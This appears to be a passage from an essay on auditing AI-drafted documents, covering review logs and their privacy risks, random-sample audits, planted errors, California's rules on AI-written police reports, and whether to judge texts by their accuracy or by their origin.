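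An empty log is just as ambiguous, since a careful reviewer of a sound draft also changes nothing. A log therefore needs a way to record "checked, no change".

Logs also create privacy risks. If a clinician deletes a spouse's medical history from a patient's note, the log still contains it. A keystroke log also records every abandoned sentence and long pause, so a manager could use it to monitor how fast people work. Keeping only the first draft, the final version and the table of claims would avoid most of these risks.

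California's law on AI-written police reports deals with some of these problems. According to CalMatters, a draft doesn't count as the officer's statement unless it becomes the official report, so lawyers can't treat the software's first draft as the officer's words. Legislators also narrowed the required audit trail and restricted what software vendors may do with the data, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

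Storing drafts takes little work compared with reading them. An office with 1,000 drafts a year would need about 167 hours to spend ten minutes reading each log. Keeping all the records and examining a sample makes more sense.

### Auditing a random sample

In an independent audit, someone who didn't review the draft picks approved texts at random and checks their claims again. Reviewers don't know in advance which texts the auditor will choose, so they can't save their effort for those. If 10 percent of approved texts contain an error and the auditor always recognises one, a sample of 30 texts has a 96 percent chance of exposing at least one error (1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96). If the auditor catches only 60 percent of errors, the chance falls to about 84 percent.

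Auditors miss errors too, so a random sample works best alongside planted errors. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used both to test an AI program that looks for mistakes in published papers. For 60 randomly chosen papers in which the program had flagged a potentially substantive mistake, people checked whether each of the 316 potential mistakes was real. The researchers also planted 90 mistakes in other papers to see how many the program missed, which they couldn't have learned by checking only what it had flagged.

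Auditing only suspicious texts has the same weakness. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates checks on payments in SNAP, the American food aid programme. When reviewers examined only cases flagged by AI, between 17 and 21 jurisdictions met the target for errors, depending on how many detectable errors the AI caught. Adding ordinary review, which can find errors in unflagged cases, raised this to between 25 and 27. Although this is a simulation, the point also applies to an auditor who examines only drafts that sound like a chatbot, because drafts edited to hide their origin would escape review.

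A narrow audit can also reassure people while testing little. The organisers of a large AI conference used software to check a random sample of 100 AI-written peer reviews for invented citations, according to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026). Even if such a sample contained none, the true rate could be as high as 3 percent. The check would also miss false statements that cite real papers or cite nothing.

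An auditor can also approve texts without checking them, by reading the reviewer's table and agreeing with it. Auditors should therefore open the sources before they see the reviewer's verdicts. Each audit then takes about as long as the original check. If a full check takes half an hour, auditing 5 percent of 1,000 texts a year takes 25 hours.

### Judging accuracy or origin

An organisation can also reduce the motive to hide AI use by penalising false claims and missing sources, whether a person or AI wrote the text. A rule that rejects or penalises AI text gives careful users a reason to disguise it. Some motive may remain without such a rule, because people tend to trust a writer less after learning that AI helped.

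Disclosure without automatic penalty means a writer can report AI use without losing the job, the grade or the publication for it. The organisation should also audit disclosed and undisclosed texts at the same rate. If it audits disclosed texts more often, it will find more errors among people who are honest about using AI, even if their work is no worse. No trial seems to have tested whether such a rule makes people more open or more accurate.

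Keeping a text's origin visible is still useful. An organisation that discovers a model regularly invents a certain kind of reference can recheck all of that model's texts only if it knows which ones they are. People affected by a document may also need to know how it was written. In a press release from the California State Senate, Kate Chatfield of the California Public Defenders Association argues that police narratives often become "the default truth" even when they contain errors. A defence lawyer who knows that software drafted a police report can ask whether the officer remembers a disputed detail.

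But a label doesn't always make people more critical. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) describes an experiment in which education experts saw identical student work with a deliberately inaccurate score, attributed to either a person or an AI system. According to Monash University's *AI blind spot*, the more than 1,300 teachers who took part were significantly less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade when they thought AI had given it. Reviewers who know that AI wrote a text could likewise check it less, although grades differ from prose and a councillor who distrusts chatbots may check it more.

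Most workplaces would probably do better to record a text's origin but judge the text by its accuracy. Reviewers, auditors and people with a legal interest could see the record, but AI use alone would not count against the writer. This works only if someone has time to check the content. Wikipedia's volunteers often don't, so they can justify a ban on AI text more easily than a council with only a few notices to check each week. The approach also doesn't suit companies that pay specifically for human judgment.
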